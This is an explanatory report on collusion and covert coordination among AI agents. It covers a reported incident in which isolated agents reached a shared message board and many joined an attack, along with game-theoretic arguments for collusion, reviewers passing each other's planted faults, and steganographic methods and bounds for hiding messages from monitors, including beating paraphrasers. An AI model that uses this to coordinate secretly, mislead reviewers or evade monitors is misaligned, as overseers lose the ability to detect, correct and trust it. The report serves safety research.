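# Collusion and covert coordination among AI instances: from a worry to a partly formed research paradigm

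## What covert coordination among AI instances means, and what a paradigm is

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another reached a shared message board that one of them had set up. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

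Covert coordination is coordination between AI systems that their overseer does not see or cannot read. The overseer may be a developer, a company that deploys the systems, or a person or program that monitors them. The worry is that copies of a model, or several different models working on one job, might act together against the overseer's wishes while each appears to behave well when examined alone. Economists and lawyers have long studied collusion between firms. Experiments on collusion between large language models, the text-generating systems on which current agents run, began only around 2023. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) described their paper, *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, as the first to formalise and investigate secret collusion among the most advanced models.

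### One model, many instances

A trained model is a large file of numbers. To run it, an operator loads the file onto chips and feeds it text, and the operator can run many copies at once. Each running copy is an instance, with its own task and its own context (the text it is processing). An instance that acts over many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, is an agent.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that has finished training has the hardware to run a great many copies. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts the number in the millions, based on the size of the computing clusters he expects by about 2027. The OpenAI experiments of July 2026 already used tens of thousands of agents, according to Wijk and colleagues.

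Developers run instances side by side because much of the work can be divided among them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine parallel Claude agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings through a common forum. In 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000, they closed 97% of the performance gap set by the task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The OpenAI agents also had a forum for sharing findings. Anthropic's agents were allowed to use theirs, and they used it for the assigned task.

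Work on this scale soon produces more output than people can read. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The obvious remedy is to have another instance do some of the reviewing. A person or model that reads an agent's outputs to find misconduct is called a monitor. Several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe go further and are built entirely around AI systems that check or challenge one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) names two: adversarial training, which hardens a model against inputs designed to make it fail, and scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge unaided. It notes that both rely on the AI systems not cooperating with each other. A checker that sides with the system it reviews is worse than no checker, because the overseer continues to trust it.

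### Four things that go by the name of collusion

Hammond and colleagues note that collusion has no universal definition. They take it to mean, generally, secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, usually in breach of some law, rule or ethical standard. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report, also includes secrecy in its definition, and adds that the collaboration must circumvent the rules or objectives of the system's designer. Motwani and colleagues don't require secrecy and define collusion as agents coordinating in ways that depart from the designer's intended rules. Only what they call "secret collusion" requires hidden channels made to look innocent.

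The choice of definition affects which cases count as collusion. The agents on the OpenAI message board wrote to one another in text that a person could read. Under the definition of Motwani and colleagues, they colluded, though not secretly. If the definition requires secrecy, whether they colluded depends on whether a channel counts as secret when no overseer has noticed it. In this report, collusion means cooperation between agents that gains them something at the expense of the people or rules they should be serving, whether or not they hide it.

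The older concept of collusion also fits AI systems poorly in ways that rewording the definition won't fix. Hammond and colleagues observe that it is hard to attribute an intention to collude to a simple trading algorithm. The classic cases also involve rivals who would compete if left alone and who gain by agreeing not to. AI agents may instead share a goal from the start, and the problem may be that the goal is wrong.

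Under the one word, researchers study at least four different behaviours, and evidence about one carries over poorly to the rest.

The word "covert" first brings to mind hidden messages. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside text or data that looks ordinary. For example, a traveller might arrange with a friend beforehand that a certain remark about the weather means the surprise party is on. A postman who reads her postcard learns only that it rained. Motwani and colleagues explain that the sender and receiver must share a way of writing the message and a way of reading it. If they did not start out with one, they must each arrive at the same choice independently.

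Open but unauthorised communication uses messages that anyone who finds them can understand. Two pupils who pass a note during an exam are breaking the rules, even if any teacher who picks it up can read it. The OpenAI message board is an example of this kind of coordination. An overseer misses it by not looking at the channel or not knowing the channel exists.

Two colleagues can sign off each other's expense claims without opening the receipts, even if they have never discussed doing so. This is improper mutual approval. Among AI instances, it occurs when a reviewer passes another instance's bad work though it could have caught the fault. The records look complete and are openly available, but the behaviour is hard to study because a reviewer who is careless or not very good leaves exactly the same records.

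Tacit coordination is matching behaviour that the parties reach without exchanging any message. For example, the owners of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can read each other's price boards, and both learn that a price cut only starts a price war. Pricing algorithms may have learned the same thing. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite a study that found margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations and by 9% in non-monopoly markets. They read this as strong evidence of collusion, but they are inferring it from prices, since algorithms that never communicate leave no agreement for an investigator to find. Programs that react to each other's prices can also produce results that benefit no one, as when two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million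 in 2011.

Hammond and colleagues note that two agents can make matching decisions without communicating, because of a common cause. For instances of the same model, shared training is an obvious common cause, so agreement between them is weak evidence of collusion until someone has worked out how often they would agree without colluding.

*A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, which deals with agents competing in markets, classifies collusion differently, into three strategies: tacit coordination, cartels formed in natural language, and steganographic collaboration. The cartels correspond roughly to open communication. Mutual approval is not included, which is understandable because rival sellers do not audit one another.

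### Capability, propensity and the monitor's view

AI safety researchers distinguish capability, what a model can do when pushed, from propensity, what it tends to do unasked. Watching a locksmith pick a lock in a workshop shows that he can open his neighbour's front door, but it doesn't settle whether he ever does so.

To measure a capability, experimenters have to elicit it, using prompting, training or other help to bring it out. Motwani and colleagues listed the separate abilities that different forms of steganography demand and tested models on each through structured prompts. They also took steps to deal with refusals, because a refusal is evidence about a model's propensity in that situation but reveals almost nothing about its capability. Even a determined test yields only a lower limit, since a better prompt or more training might bring out more. Motwani and colleagues treated the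 incentives to collude as a separate question from the ability.

Propensity is hard to study for the opposite reason. The more an experimenter arranges, such as a goal that rewards collusion or a hint that a partner is available, the less the resulting behaviour counts as spontaneous. This makes unplanned incidents valuable. Nobody had told the OpenAI agents to look for each other, for example. But their behaviour still reflects particular conditions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that went looking for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

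How much an overseer can learn also depends on what the monitor can access. Motwani and colleagues distinguish a monitor that reads every message between agents from one that can also inspect each agent's internal state and run simulations of it. Either kind may only observe, or may also be able to intervene by inserting its own messages. A monitor with the deeper access may also be able to change the agents' states. In practice, a monitor often has an intermediate level of access because it can read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Wijk and colleagues had this text for the OpenAI agents in more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which let them report the agents' stated reasons as well as their actions.

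A monitor that reads only messages would catch the pupils' note but miss the meaning of the postcard. At the petrol stations it would have no messages to read, and to catch the expense claims it would have to repeat the review by opening the receipts. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim: coordination can be indistinguishable from harmless interaction even to an overseer who observes all communication. They also argue that agents which are safe individually can form an unsafe system. If they are right, a developer cannot establish that a group of agents is safe by testing each one separately. Their argument is about what the structure of such systems permits, and they don't estimate how often any of this happens. They describe their stance as anticipatory, aimed at threats that few people have yet observed in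 practice.

### Kuhn's paradigm, and a field said to lack one

The modern sense of "paradigm" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn used the word in several senses. The broadest, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers the whole network of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work. After a critic complained about the variety of senses, Kuhn added a postscript in 1970 that stressed a narrower one, the exemplar, which is a particular piece of solved research that a community takes as its model.

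Lavoisier's chemistry textbook is one of Kuhn's examples of an exemplar. It presented a theory and applied it to real problems using the chemical balance, so readers learned how to approach the next problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles, suggests ways to solve them, and sets the standard by which scientists judge proposed solutions. Once a community has an exemplar, its members can do what Kuhn called normal science, solving puzzles by familiar methods with a reasonable hope of success, and their solutions accumulate.

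Before a field has a paradigm, it goes through what Kuhn sometimes called the pre-paradigm period. Competing schools have their own procedures, theories and even assumptions about what the world contains, and they spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. The period ends when one school solves some of the shared problems so impressively that members of the other schools join it. Once researchers agree on that solution, they come to agree on vocabulary, instruments and standards.

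People who call AI alignment pre-paradigmatic are borrowing this picture. Their complaint is that researchers trying to make AI systems pursue what people want of them have not settled what good work looks like. Recent papers support this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on a series of essays by the researcher Nora Ammann on what should count as evidence in alignment and how to measure progress, questions a settled field seldom has to ask. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the name covers several technical ideals that may conflict. For instance, training a model to state fewer falsehoods might also strengthen the abilities it would need to deceive its developers. This argument is conceptual, and the paper leaves the size of any such effect to future experiments.

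Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Some want researchers to spend more time explaining their assumptions to one another. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would turn good habits, such as registering a study's design in advance, into enforceable rules. Kuhn's account gives little support to either route to a paradigm, because it holds that consensus forms around an achievement. It gives equally little support to announcing a new field. Motwani and colleagues wrote that they were establishing "the subfield of secret collusion", and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues introduced "multi-agent security" as a discipline while reporting that the relevant work was scattered across cryptography, game theory, AI safety and elsewhere. A name and an agenda may attract people, but Kuhn's test for a paradigm is whether those people then copy a particular piece of work.

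Kuhn's account of paradigms should be applied here with caution, if at all. His book concerns the natural sciences, and he saw no such pattern in the social sciences, though the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that scholars in many other fields have found his account useful. Research on AI collusion is an odd fit because it studies commercial products that their makers replace within months, and it aims to prevent collusion as much as to understand it.

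### Five working marks

Kuhn left no checklist for deciding whether a field has a paradigm. He would probably have distrusted one, because he held that scientists judge new work by its likeness to an exemplar rather than by rules. A checklist is still useful when researchers don't agree on an exemplar. The five criteria below are this report's own, adapted from his account, and research on AI collusion so far meets them only in part.

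1. An agreed definition. Researchers who share a model piece of work share its vocabulary. While definitions of collusion differ over secrecy, two groups could watch the same agents and count different things.

2. A test that other groups reuse. In machine learning this usually means a testbed, a task environment that several groups can run and compare results on. Motwani and colleagues released a software framework called CASE for evaluating collusion. Release makes reuse possible; the mark requires that other groups take it up.

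3. A measure with a known baseline. Suppose an instance approves 90 out of 100 faulty pieces of work by another copy of itself. The figure means little until someone knows how many of the same 100 it approves when it believes a stranger wrote them.

4. Results that build on and correct one another. A failed replication counts towards this as much as a successful extension does, because a group can only correct another's result if both accept the same way of measuring it.

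5. A shown link to behaviour outside the test. Among the qualities that Kuhn thought scientists look for in a theory is scope, meaning that its consequences reach beyond the data it set out to explain. The need is sharper in safety research, where the test matters only for the sake of what happens in use. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues judged that the vast majority of work on AI collusion was either speculative or confined to learning agents in simple settings. Evidence of a link might be a test score that predicted which models went on to coordinate in deployment, or a real incident that followed the same course as an earlier experiment.

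## Why separate AI instances might or might not work together against their overseers

People were arguing about collusion between AI systems long before anyone could run an experiment on it. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, recalls that around 1990 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him to publish one of his ideas. The idea was that people could get trustworthy answers from AI systems they did not trust, as long as the systems were diverse, checked one another and would not cooperate. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes a similar hope, called "AI checks and balances", in which some AI systems would critique, supervise and even rewrite others. The whole might then be safe even if no single system was.

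Using AIs to check other AIs fails if the checkers side with the systems they check. Most early writing on whether they would is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and it relies on game theory because there was nothing to test. How far each argument applies to today's language models depends on its premises.

### What rivals gain by cooperating

In his 2015 essay *On heterogeneous objectives*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the worry about collusion in order to answer it. He imagines two agents that each have a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns the thief 1 point. If the other agent interferes, the theft fails, the thief loses 2 points and the other agent gains 1. It seems that no cookie should ever go missing, because each agent has a strong incentive to stop the other.

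Suppose that both agents try to steal on the same day. The first agent's score is then:

| | The second lets the theft pass | The second interferes |
|---|---|---|
| **The first lets the theft pass** | 1 | −2 |
| **The first interferes** | 2 | −1 |

Each agent gains a point by interfering, whatever the other does. If the agents meet only once, and each takes the other's choice as given, both interfere and no cookies are stolen. If they meet every day, they can keep a truce in which each lets thefts pass as long as the other does. Each then earns 1 point a day. An agent that breaks the truce earns 2 points that day and nothing afterwards, because the other starts interfering and the thefts stop. An agent therefore does at least as well by keeping the truce if it values a point tomorrow at least half as much as a point today.

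Christiano then considers ways to prevent cooperation and finds that each leaves another route open. A designer can let the agents meet only once, but they might still commit in advance to a deal. If they can't make commitments, they might communicate or see each other's reasoning. If they can't do that either, each might know enough about how the other thinks to predict what it will do. On this view, the agents end up colluding unless the designer has blocked every route. A cautious designer would assume that a system with one part pursuing X and another pursuing Y will end up pursuing some mixture of the two.

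Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the same thought further in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because they could reason about one another's code and people could not. In one example, a system that secretly wants to make staples submits a nanotechnology design, and a system that secretly wants to make paperclips has to check it. The first system could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve, even though the first system doesn't know what the checker wants.

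Two AI systems can collude without sharing a goal if each expects to do better by colluding than under human control. Suppose each values its own control of the future at 1, and either a shutdown or the other's control at 0. If they remove the humans and toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5, compared with 0 if people shut both down. The gain disappears only if their goals are so opposed that one would rather be shut down than risk the other winning.

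This reasoning does not show that humans would be the ones excluded. A critic of *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, an online essay that reaches a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's, notes in the discussion of the essay that colonial powers fought each other for territory. The peoples they met fared better or worse partly according to which power they sided with. An AI system that shared some human aims might likewise side with people against the other systems. The essay answers that powerful parties shut out weaker ones because they can negotiate with each other faster and more often. Checks among the AI systems might not protect people either. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the concern that such systems could treat each other fairly and still act towards people like an unchecked government.

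Yudkowsky's argument fails if the systems cannot verify each other's commitments, and he says that human-level intelligences cannot meet this requirement. No current model can check another model's commitments by reading its weights, the numbers set during training, so his argument predicts little about the agents that companies run today.

### Copies of the same model

The argument that AI agents would collude needs fewer steps when the agents are copies of the same model. They have the same weights and differ only in the text they are processing. If training gave the model an aim its developers did not intend, every copy has that aim. Copies that want the same outcome have nothing to bargain over. Each can also predict what another will do by working out what it would do in the other's place.

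Each of these steps can fail. Instances with identical weights behave identically only when given identical input, and an instance told to "write this program" has quite different input from one told to "find the faults in this program". Training may also have left the model with no lasting aim.

Even if there is such an aim, whether copies cooperate depends on what it is. If the model wants a certain outcome in the world, such as more paperclips, any copy can work for it, and it doesn't matter which one succeeds. But if each copy wants a high score on its own task, the copies have no more reason to help each other than two chess players who both want to win. A reviewer that earns its score by finding faults has as much reason to expose a copy's mistakes as a stranger's.

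*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* illustrates the step about prediction with two criminals who agree to say they were in a café. If they know each other well, they can give the police matching details about the food and conversation without rehearsing. If they know each other even better, they may not need to agree on the café. A third suspect whom they barely know will give a different story and look like the liar, although nobody planned to exclude him. The essay argues that superintelligences would resemble the first two because good reasoners converge on the same methods; copies of a model don't need to converge because they start out alike.

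The prediction does not have to be perfect. If p is the probability that a copy makes the same choice as the deciding instance, then on the day both agents steal, letting the theft pass is worth p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, and interfering is worth 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p. Letting it pass is better when p is above two-thirds. At p = 0.9, letting it pass is worth 0.7 points and interfering is worth −0.7.

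This calculation assumes that the instance treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. If the instance considers only what its choice will cause, interfering gains a point at any value of p, because nothing it does can change the copy's decision. Philosophers still dispute which way of reasoning is correct. Christiano regards the way a system reasons as partly a design decision, because developers choose the pressures under which it learns to decide. The argument from prediction fails for copies that ignore the link between their choices, and for copies whose situations differ so much that "the same choice" has no clear meaning.

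### Conditions that a designer controls

Agents that could collude won't necessarily do so. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that collusion depends on circumstances a designer can arrange, and he listed six of them.

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of actors** | there are few | there are many |
| **Defectors** | partial collusion is enough | one defector ruins it |
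| **Likeness** | actors share histories and objectives | histories differ and objectives conflict |
| **Communication** | any pair can exchange information | information flows through limited channels |
| **Decisions** | actors decide repeatedly and can observe each other | each decides once and sees little |
| **Knowledge** | everyone knows that these conditions hold | actors lack shared knowledge of their strategic situation |

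Drexler adds that the right-hand column is mostly good engineering anyway. Anyone who wants reliable answers has reason to ask several different systems for proposals and to have others criticise them. It is also natural to give each system only the information its task requires. He concludes that an overseer could safely use even superintelligent systems that nobody trusts individually. His argument concerns systems that answer questions and assumes that people can control what information reaches them. An agent with a web browser and a command line fits that description much less well.

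The number of actors matters because any of them might report the rest. Suppose that 20 reviewers know of some misconduct and that each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If they are copies that all reach the same decision, the chance is still 90%. Extra reviewers are therefore a safeguard only to the extent that they differ. They can even make matters worse if the misconduct needs only some of them to collude, because each one is another possible accomplice.

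Using different models is the obvious response, but models from rival companies may be less diverse than they seem, because developers train them on much the same text. Companies also have a reason to run many copies of whichever model does the job best.

Without memory, instances lose another way to cooperate. A second critic of *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* points out that much software answers a request and then keeps no record of it. An AI system that runs this way might assess an intensive care patient's treatment plan and, milliseconds later, a building's stability, without knowing who asked or whether anyone was watching. Such systems cannot keep up a truce like the one over the cookies, because neither side remembers whether the other honoured it. But agents now work for hours on a task and can leave notes for later instances in shared files, and the OpenAI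 agents had their message board. Tendencies trained into the weights also persist even when an instance remembers nothing of earlier requests.

Without memory or messages, instances would have to settle on the same plan independently. Shared weights may help them do that, but they must also choose the same moment to act. An instance may be unable to tell a real opportunity from a test, and if it acts during a test, it reveals itself to the overseer. These obstacles are most effective against plans that require precise timing. They do little to prevent a standing habit, such as going easy on faults in other agents' work, because each instance can follow that habit without knowing what the others are doing.

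### What training rewards

Training could discourage collusion as well as cause it. Developers adjust a model by gradient descent. They run the model on an example, measure how bad its output is (the loss), and change the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Christiano observes that this procedure judges an output only against other outputs for the same input. In the simple case where the loss has a single valley with no false bottoms, a theorem makes the point precise. Write Bᵢ for the input in round i, fᵢ for the model at that stage, f′ for any fixed alternative model, and ℓ for the loss. Over n rounds,

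Σ ℓ(fᵢ(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) ≤ Σ ℓ(f′(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) + R(n),

where R(n), called the regret, grows more slowly than n. The trained model does about as well as any alternative would have done on the inputs that actually arrived. If stopping a theft scores better on today's input, training favours stopping it, even if a truce would have brought better inputs later. A reviewer whose developers score it separately on each fault gets no credit for a favour that another instance might return.

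Christiano does not claim that this settles the matter. The loss of a real neural network has many local minima, so the theorem does not strictly apply. He also accepts that training might produce a model that pursues its own goals and colludes to achieve them. His argument covers only systems trained by scoring each action on its immediate results, and he agrees that nobody should rely on rivalry between agents with conflicting long-term goals.

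Training has since moved towards the cases he excluded. Developers now reward agents for completing long tasks together, which gives the authoring and reviewing agents a common score. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* (2026), an online essay, argues that training agents to coordinate on large coding projects also teaches them to put the group first. Its author doubts that developers can teach agents to cooperate only for approved purposes, because approved and forbidden cooperation are structured in much the same way. The essay reports no experiment measuring how far the habit carries over. If the argument is right, differing rewards offer less protection than they did in 2015, and developers have removed some of that protection to make their agents more useful.

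### Two reviewers who miss the same faults

Even where no collusion occurs, copies can fail together. Suppose that two instances review the same 1,000 faulty pieces of code, and that each of them misses 10%. The share that gets past both depends on the correlation between their misses, ρ, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide:

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

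The first term is the overlap expected by chance. If the reviewers err independently, both miss 1% of the faults, or 10 of the 1,000. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%, or 55. If the second reviewer always follows the first, both miss 10%, or 100, and the second review catches nothing the first missed. An overseer who assumes independence when the correlation is 0.5 lets through five and a half times as many faults as expected.

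Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and the overseer finds that 5.5% get past both. Two copies with a common blind spot could produce that figure, but so could two reviewers without one, if the second colludes by repeating the first's verdict on a random half of the cases. They would both miss 10% of the faults in that half and 1% in the other half, where they err independently, for an average of 5.5%. Repeating those verdicts leaves the second reviewer's overall miss rate at 10%.

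Under either explanation, each reviewer alone misses another 4.5% of the faults, and both catch the remaining 85.5%. Collecting more reviews of the same kind would therefore make these figures more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

An experimenter has to change the review to separate these explanations. If the second reviewer cannot see the first one's verdict, any extra overlap caused by copying should disappear. Overlap from a shared blind spot would remain, as would overlap from tacit coordination, in which each reviewer independently goes easy on work that looks like it came from a copy of itself. To distinguish these two, the experimenter can show a reviewer the same fault attributed to different authors, as later experiments on mutual approval did.

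Colluding reviewers can also concentrate their misses on particular faults. Suppose agents planted 20 of the 1,000 faults deliberately. If the reviewers pass those 20 and catch everything else, their joint miss rate is 2%. By that measure they look better than two honest reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, even though they let through every planted fault.

Counting several copies of one model as a single source of evidence guards against both shared error and collusion, so it is prudent when an overseer has to act before anyone knows which is the cause. The remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer that cannot detect a fault needs better training or a second reviewer with different weaknesses. If the reviewer detected the fault and passed it anyway, better training won't help and might only make it more selective about which faults it passes.

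### Choosing what to test first

Researchers who wanted to replace these arguments with experiments had to start with some part of them. They could not study bargains between superintelligences because nobody had one to study. Shared aims were hard to test because nobody could reliably read a model's aims from its weights. An experimenter could give models an aim in their instructions, but any collusion that followed would not be spontaneous.

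Reviews of code were easier to stage, but an experimenter had to rule out a common blind spot before reporting collusion.

Hidden messages offered a clearer outcome. Without knowing what the models want, an experimenter can measure whether the receiver recovers the message and whether the monitor notices it. Such experiments test capability, and Motwani and colleagues started with them. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* also recommends separating capability from propensity. It proposes that researchers deliberately make models very good at coordinating, to find out which safeguards hold in the worst case.

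Early experiments on collusion studied hidden messages, which left out much of the older argument. In Christiano's account, agents can keep a truce by watching each other's actions. Copies of the same AI might also coordinate by predicting each other. An experiment on hidden messages would not detect either kind of coordination.

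## What the mathematics of hidden messages allows

Hidden messages were also a convenient starting point because cryptographers had already defined steganography. They had worked out what each party knows, when a message counts as hidden, and how well the best possible detector could do. AI researchers could use those definitions and ask whether language models fit them.

### Two prisoners and a warden

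Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, published the prisoners' problem in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They can write to each other, but the warden's agents carry the letters and the warden reads every one. He allows the letters because he hopes to deceive one of the prisoners with a forgery. The prisoners accept his terms because they have no other way to communicate, but they insist on being able to check that each letter is genuine.

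The prisoners can use that check to hide a message. Simmons's later paper *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* summarises how they can give up some of their protection against forgery and use the freed capacity for a covert message, without affecting the open one. Under reasonable conditions, discovering that the covert message exists can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

Ordinary encryption would not help the prisoners, because it hides only the content of a message, and the warden would stop any letter he could not read. Steganography hides the fact that there is a message at all. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) gives an example in which the warden learns nothing about the content of the hidden message but can tell with certainty that the prisoners are sending one.

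### Cachin's measure

Cachin treats the warden as a statistician who sees a text and must choose between two explanations for it. Write P_C(x) for the probability that an ordinary sender produces the text x, and P_S(x) for the probability that a sender with a hidden message produces it. The relative entropy between the two is

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) ln [P_C(x) / P_S(x)].

The ratio in brackets compares how likely the text is under each explanation. Its logarithm is zero if the text is equally likely under both, and positive if it is more likely under the ordinary-sender explanation. The sum averages this logarithm over everything an ordinary sender might write. This average, the relative entropy, is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if its relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if ε is zero. He uses base-2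 logarithms, which give ε in bits. The natural logarithm used here gives it in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

Suppose every letter opens with "Hello" or "Hi". An ordinary sender uses each half the time, while a sender with a hidden message uses "Hello" 60% of the time. If the letters are otherwise alike, the relative entropy is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02.

### The best any detector can do

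A detector is a rule that flags some set of texts, A. Its false-alarm rate, α, is the share of ordinary texts that it flags, P_C(A). Its miss rate, β, is the share of message-bearing texts that it lets through, 1 − P_S(A). Adding them gives

α + β = 1 − [P_S(A) − P_C(A)].

The best detector makes the bracket as large as possible by flagging exactly those texts that a sender with a message is more likely to write. The largest value the bracket can take is the total variation distance, V. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that V is at most √(D/2) when D is in nats. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, use these steps for radio signals, and they apply equally to text. For an ε-secure scheme, therefore,

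α + β ≥ 1 − √(ε/2).

When ε is 0.02, a detector's false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to at least 90%. Flagging 5% of texts at random gives a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 95%, which add up to 100%. The best detector for the letters flags every "Hello". It raises false alarms on 50% of ordinary letters and misses 40% of those with a hidden message, so it is barely better than guessing. An overseer who accepts false alarms on only 1% of ordinary texts will miss at least 89% of those with a message.

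The limit applies both to a human reader and to a language model with unlimited computing power, because neither can extract more evidence from a text than the text contains. But it is only a lower bound on the error, and the true error may be far higher. *Experimental Validation of Provably Covert Communication Using Software-Defined Radio* (2025) notes that Pinsker's inequality is loose for many pairs of distributions. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of ordinary texts and never in message-bearing ones, which are otherwise the same. The relative entropy is then infinite and the formula guarantees nothing, yet the best detector's error rates add up to 0.99.

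Cachin also shows that an overseer who never accuses an innocent sender has a miss rate of at least e^(−ε), or 98% when ε is 0.02. Both guarantees weaken as the sender writes more. If the sender hides a message in each of n independent texts, the relative entropies add up, so nε replaces ε.

| Texts, each with ε = 0.02 | Lowest possible sum of error rates | Lowest possible miss rate with no false alarms |
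|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 98% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 92% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100 | no guarantee | 14% |

A sender who wants to stay hidden for longer must therefore hide less in each text. Bash and colleagues cite a square root law for steganography, under which the number of symbols a sender can safely alter grows only with the square root of the length of the text. An agent that writes 100 times as much can safely alter only about ten times as many symbols. Perfect security removes this limit, because a relative entropy of zero remains zero however many texts the sender writes.

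### Perfect security and what it assumes

In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved that perfectly secure schemes are possible for any distribution of ordinary content that the parties know. They tested their method on GPT-2, an early language model, and on models that generate speech and images. The relative entropy they measured was no larger than the computer's rounding error.

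The proof assumes that sender and receiver already share a secret key, which they exchanged over a secure channel. Two instances of one model share their weights, so a key stored there would be available to both. The developer also has the weights, so the key stays secret only if the developer cannot find it. In their agenda for multi-agent security, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues illustrate hidden communication with two agents that both carry an undetected backdoor, a concealed behaviour planted in a model. An attacker who can tamper with both agents beforehand can also give them the key, but untampered instances would need to get one some other way.

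The parties must also know the exact distribution of ordinary text. Language models suit this assumption better than human letter-writers do, because a model computes a probability for every possible next word. But those probabilities change with everything in the context, and the 2022 paper concedes that the assumption is often unrealistic. Security also depends on what the overseer accepts as ordinary. Cachin points out that an encrypted message resembling random characters would be perfectly secure in a prison where all letters looked like that, but no warden would allow such letters.

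Finally, the sender must draw its text with exactly the right probabilities. In normal use, a language model only computes the probabilities, and a separate program draws the next word. In the GPT-2 experiments, software outside the model hid the message. The proof therefore concerns what a program can do with a language model. An instance without such a program would have to calculate its own probabilities and reproduce the procedure internally.

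Even when every assumption holds, a perfectly secure hidden message cannot carry more information than the randomness in ordinary text. If the prompt fully determined what an honest agent would write, only one text would be acceptable, and it could not carry a hidden message. The guarantee also no longer holds if the overseer alters the text before it reaches the recipient.

### From prisoners to AI agents

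Motwani and colleagues replaced the two prisoners with a network of any number of AI agents. Every possible group has its own channel, a shared log in which each member sees every message and knows that the others see it too. Three agents, for example, have three channels for pairs and one for all three, and each can also write notes to itself. The agents can consult outside sources and tools. They may encrypt messages only if the monitor can decrypt them, so they have to hide any secrets inside messages it can read.

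Formally, the agents' shared scheme for writing and reading hidden messages must be common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows the scheme, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The scheme may come from their weights or from the text they are processing. Agents without a shared scheme may still settle on the same obvious choice, as two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main station. Motwani and colleagues accept that weaker forms of shared knowledge are often enough in practice.

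The demands on the agents rise with the strength of the guarantee:

| Type of steganography | What it can withstand | What the agents must share, besides a way to write and read messages | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an existing text | A monitor that overlooks the changes | Nothing more | No advanced cryptography |
| Computationally secure | A monitor with limited computing power | Sampling settings, and either public keys or a common source of pseudo-random numbers | Sample from their own outputs and perform encryption |
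| Perfectly secure | Any monitor that only reads the messages | Sampling settings and a long secret key | Remember the key, compute their own output probabilities and fit the message to them exactly |

An overseer might try to destroy hidden messages by rewording everything the agents send. American postal censors reworded telegrams during the Second World War, and when one changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the reply came back, "is father dead or deceased?" Rewording disrupts messages that depend on the choice of words, but Motwani and colleagues prove that agents can still send some hidden information through an ideal paraphraser if they can choose between different meanings. For instance, an agent that may report on either of two tasks first can hide a message in the order, which doesn't change when each report is reworded.

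They also describe when an agent scores higher by colluding secretly than by working honestly or colluding openly. The agent's total score is J = g + h, where g is its score on the main task and h is its score for respecting the task's conditions. Secret collusion scores highest when collusion raises g whether or not it is secret, but lowers h only if the monitor can see it.

Motwani and colleagues also conclude that honest work beats open collusion, but that requires the further assumption that the penalty for getting caught exceeds the gain from colluding. Suppose honest work earns 10 points, collusion raises this to 15, and the penalty is 3. Open collusion then earns 12 points, which is still more than honest work.

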